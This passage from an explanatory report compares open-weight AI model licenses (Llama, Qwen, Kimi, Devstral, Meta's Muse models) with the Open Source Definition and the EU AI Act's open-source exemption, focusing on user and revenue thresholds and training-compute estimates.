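If Meta deleted only Section 2, which contains the 700-million-user clause, Google and Apple could use Llama on the same terms as everyone else. But the Burlington electric company still could not use it to run its grid, so the license would fail point 6 of the Open Source Definition. The FSF would also reject the license. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reports that in April 2026 the FSF rejected "Responsible AI" licenses, which restrict harmful uses.

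If Meta instead deleted the use policy and kept Section 2, the electric company could go ahead but Google would still need permission, so the license would fail point 5. Maffulli told Hays and Chan that OSI would not approve a license with that restriction. Sandler likewise thought Section 2 made the license "non-free and not open source".

Deleting both would still not be enough for Llama 2 and Llama 3, because their licenses ban using Llama to improve other language models. Later versions would come much closer. Deleting the use policy would also remove the EU exclusion, which is part of it. But Meta would still have to remove the licenses' separate requirement to comply with "trade compliance laws", because OSI's commentary on the Definition does not let a license make export controls one of its own conditions.

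## How European rules and later model licenses treat size thresholds

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) can object when Meta calls Llama open source, but it cannot penalize anyone for it. The EU's AI Act, however, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, exempts developers from some of their duties if they release a model under a "free and open-source licence". The exemption depends on the license itself, so calling a model "open source" in an announcement does not qualify it.

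### What the exemption is worth

The Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and are built into other companies' products. Large language models are the typical case. Since August 2, 2025, the provider of a new model, usually the company that developed it, has had to document how it trained and tested the model and show regulators the documentation if they ask. It also has to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. A provider from outside the EU has to appoint a representative in the EU.

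A free and open-source license lifts these three duties, but the provider still needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of the content it used for training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that these two duties remain because an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright.

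The exemption therefore mostly saves paperwork. The authors who sued Meta over pirated books would probably care more about the two duties that remain.

Meta may have more to gain from it than some of its competitors. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice, a set of measures that providers can adopt to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission expects companies that don't sign to prove their compliance another way, and warns that they may get more requests for information. It can fine a provider 3% of its global turnover.

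### Which licenses qualify

The AI Act does not mention user thresholds, but the Commission, which enforces the rules for these models, addressed them in its guidelines of July 18, 2025. A license qualifies as free and open-source only if it lets people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Paragraph 83 lists terms that disqualify a license, including "usage restrictions triggered by user scale thresholds". The Commission gives the example of requiring an additional license when monthly active users exceed a certain number. It doesn't name Meta, but the example closely matches Section 2 of the Llama license.

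Under paragraph 86, a provider also loses the exemption if it makes money from access to the model. The Commission counts free academic use combined with charges for commercial use or "use over a certain scale" as monetization, but allows providers to sell optional support. This paragraph applies less clearly to Llama, because Section 2 requires permission and sets no price. Meta could in theory give Google a free license, but the terms would still be disqualified under paragraph 83 because they require an additional license.

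The Commission and OSI agree about user thresholds but not about forbidden uses. OSI rejects any license that rules out a field of endeavor, even a dangerous one. Paragraph 84 of the guidelines lets a license restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular groups. A license that let everyone use a model for anything except writing malware could therefore qualify under the AI Act but fail the Open Source Definition.

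The difference fits the exemption's purpose. The Act favors open models because they can help research and the European economy, and because publishing the weights and information about the model already provides some transparency. A ban on malware doesn't interfere with these benefits. But the guidelines are not entirely consistent, because paragraph 80 allows no restrictions on use except those that ensure credit and the sharing of the model on similar terms. A provider that relies on paragraph 84 therefore depends on the Commission reading the two paragraphs together.

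The Llama licenses might not qualify even without Section 2. The "Built with Llama" label is probably acceptable as a form of credit. The ban on operating critical infrastructure is more doubtful, since it covers harmless work as well as dangerous work. Llama 2 and Llama 3 also forbid using the model to improve other language models, which has little to do with safety. Llama 4 offers no license to developers based in the EU, although the Commission says anyone interested must be able to obtain a model freely. The Commission allows identity checks only if they don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

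The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A provider could argue in court that a threshold of 700 million users leaves a license open enough. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so the provider would have to be willing to litigate. The Commission also plans to update the guidelines as technology and the market change.

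### When the exemption matters

The most powerful models lose the exemption whatever their license. The Act assumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication). The provider of such a model has all the usual duties and must also test it for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

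A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of weights by the number of training tokens and then by six. Some newer models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and for these only the active weights count. Applying this to the sizes and token counts that Meta has published gives the following estimates:

| Model | Weights active per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
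|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | about 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | about 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |

Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is more than three times the systemic-risk threshold, while the newer Llama 4 Maverick's is less than a quarter of the threshold. Meta's model cards also list far more training time for Llama 3.1 405B (30.84 million GPU hours) than for Maverick (2.38 million). The compute estimate for Maverick may be too low because Meta trained it partly on the outputs of a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, and including the compute used to produce those outputs would raise the total.

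The user threshold makes no difference to Meta's duties in Europe for Llama 3.1 405B, because the model would not get the exemption even under the Apache license. For Llama 2 70B and probably Maverick, Meta could have avoided some documentation by using a different license. The smallest Llama 2 model may not be covered, since its training used slightly fewer than the 10²³ operations that the Commission uses as a rough test for a general-purpose model.

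None of this has been urgent for Meta. The Act gives providers until August 2, 2027, to comply for models that were on the European market before August 2, 2025, and Meta released every version of Llama before that 2025 date. The exemption matters more for newer models, whose developers have mostly chosen different thresholds.

### Size thresholds in other licenses

Alibaba's license for its early Qwen models, which it also used for the largest Qwen2.5 model in 2024, is similar to Meta's. It requires a company to request permission to use the model commercially in a product with more than 100 million monthly active users. That threshold is a seventh of Meta's, but Alibaba counts only the users of that product. A company with a billion users could therefore put Qwen into a small new app without asking, but would need Meta's permission to use Llama in the same app.

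Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, set a much milder requirement for its Kimi K2 model in July 2025. It added one sentence to the MIT license, a short, standard open source license. The added sentence, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, requires a commercial product built on the model to prominently display "Kimi K2" on its user interface if the product has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The company behind the product doesn't need permission or have to pay.

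The sentence still caused some disagreement among open source specialists. Maffulli (2025) raised it on OSI's license discussion list in *A new kind of badgeware license?* "Badgeware" is software whose license requires users to display the developer's name or logo. In a reply, Fleming (2025) argued that the clause breaks point 6 or point 10 of the Open Source Definition, because a product might not have a user interface on which to display anything. Point 10 requires licenses to be neutral about technology. He thought the clause would be acceptable if it applied only to products with a user interface. He didn't object to the threshold itself, though this was one participant's opinion and not a ruling by OSI.

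The Commission might well accept the Kimi K2 license too. The guidelines disqualify "usage restrictions" that depend on the number of users, but a duty to give credit is hardly the kind of restriction the Commission had in mind, since the guidelines expressly allow licenses to require attribution.

In December 2025, France's Mistral went in the opposite direction with Devstral 2, a programming model that also comes under what Mistral calls a modified MIT license. The modification, quoted in *7 posts tagged "janky-licenses"* (Willison, 2026), withdraws all rights from any company with more than $20 million in global revenue in the preceding month. A regional supermarket chain could easily earn that much. The limit also applies to the company's employees, so on a literal reading, a cashier at the supermarket could not use Devstral 2 for a hobby project at home. Mistral released a smaller version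 under the Apache license, which has no such limit.

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The license in Moonshot's *Kimi-K3* keeps the label requirement and its two thresholds, but adds a rule for "Model as a Service" companies. These companies let customers run or adapt a language model with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data, for example through a programming interface. If such a company and its affiliates have more than $20 million in total revenue over any 12 consecutive months, it must reach an agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially.

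The rule covers all of the company's revenue, not just what it earns from Kimi. But it does not apply to companies that build the model into a consumer app, and it exempts purely internal use. The photo-sharing company with a billion users would need Meta's permission to sort its invoices with Llama, but could use Kimi K3 for this without asking permission or displaying a label.

The technology blog Interconnected called the threshold of $20 million a year "comically low" and noted that almost every platform that resells models already exceeds it. In practice, Moonshot requires nearly all resellers to make a deal. Still, seven providers were already offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to models, on the day Moonshot released the weights. Willison noticed that most of them charged the same price as Moonshot, and he gave Moonshot credit for calling the model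 "open weight" and not "open source".

| License | Threshold | What counts toward it | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 to Llama 4 | 700 million monthly users | All the company's products, in the month before release | Permission from Meta |
| Early Qwen models and Qwen2.5-72B | 100 million monthly users | The product that uses the model | Permission from Alibaba |
| Kimi K2 | 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | The product that uses the model | A label |
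| Devstral 2 | $20 million in monthly revenue | The whole company | Loss of all rights |
| Kimi K3, for hosting businesses | $20 million over 12 months | The company and its affiliates | An agreement with Moonshot |
| Kimi K3, for other products | 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | The product that uses the model | A label |

Meta's threshold is by far the highest, and a start-up that later outgrows it can keep the Llama model it already uses. A small hosting company that builds its business on Kimi K3 will need Moonshot's agreement once its revenue passes $20 million.

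### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Meta changed its own licensing in 2026, when it moved from Llama to a new line of models called Muse. It released the first open Muse model, Muse Glimmer, on August 10. Hugging Face (2026) reported that day that the model has 30 billion weights, comes under the Apache license and suits people who want to run a model on their own hardware. Companies of any size, including Google and Apple, can use it without asking Meta. Its weights, unlike those of every Llama model, come under terms that OSI accepts for software.

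Meta followed on October 15 with Muse Spark Open, a far larger model released on less generous terms. It has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active for any one token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announces a new Muse Model License, whose "limited commercial terms" let many developers use the model without paying. The announcement does not specify who has to pay.

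Two accounts of the license report a $20 million limit but differ on the period it covers and the companies it applies to. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that a company needs a separate agreement only if it hosts the model and sells access to it, and its gross revenue over a 12-month period exceeds $20 million. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, puts the limit at $20 million a month across the whole business and applies it to companies "deploying the model", which seems to cover more than hosting.

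The difference affects which companies need a license. If a travel agency earns $30 million a month and uses the model in its booking app, it owes Meta nothing on Riley's account but probably needs a license on Lambert's. A hosting company with revenue of $50 million a year is over Riley's annual limit but far below Lambert's monthly one.

Riley's version seems more likely because it is more specific and closely resembles the rule Moonshot had adopted three months earlier. Lambert also writes that developers set such limits to share in the revenue of companies that resell their models, which is a reason to target hosts rather than travel agencies.

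Neither account mentions a limit on monthly active users, so Meta appears to have replaced the 700-million clause with a revenue limit. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2023 that Meta's aim was to get a share of what cloud companies earn from its models. If Riley is right, the new license suits that aim much better than the old one did. Under the new terms, Snap could put the model in its chatbot without a separate agreement. Groq, which Meta lists as a host for Muse Spark Open, would need one if its revenue was over the limit.

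Other restrictions from the Llama years remain. According to Riley, products built on the model must show a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and Meta forbids military and critical infrastructure uses. OSI's case against Llama would apply to this license too, since the forbidden uses conflict with point 6 of the Definition even if no company reaches $20 million. Meta avoids the old argument in its announcement by calling the model "open-weight". Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was less careful, telling reporters that "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models", which implies that Meta does open-source the others.

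Constantin argues that the AI Act's exemption rewards this policy of opening weaker models and keeping the best ones closed. The argument fits Muse Glimmer but probably not Muse Spark Open, because the Commission also disqualifies licenses that require separate commercial terms for specific uses, and hosting is a specific use. Muse Spark Open may also be too large for the exemption. With 42 billion active weights, it would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 40 trillion training tokens, roughly the number Meta used for one of its Llama 4 models.

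Lambert, who had defended Llama 2 in 2023, thought Muse Spark Open was the strongest American open-weight model "by quite some margin" and that its license was what was most likely to hold it back. In his view, the license combined almost every restriction he had criticized in others. He was particularly concerned that the terms also cover the model's outputs, which leaves developers unsure whether they can safely use those outputs to train other models.

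He doubted that Meta would enforce much of this. Almost nobody had complied with the labeling rules for Llama and Kimi. He expected many companies to ignore the new license too, and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. He wrote that licenses had not yet determined which models people used, but that this could change. In his view, a company trying to win developers back was taking an unnecessary risk by writing its own license.
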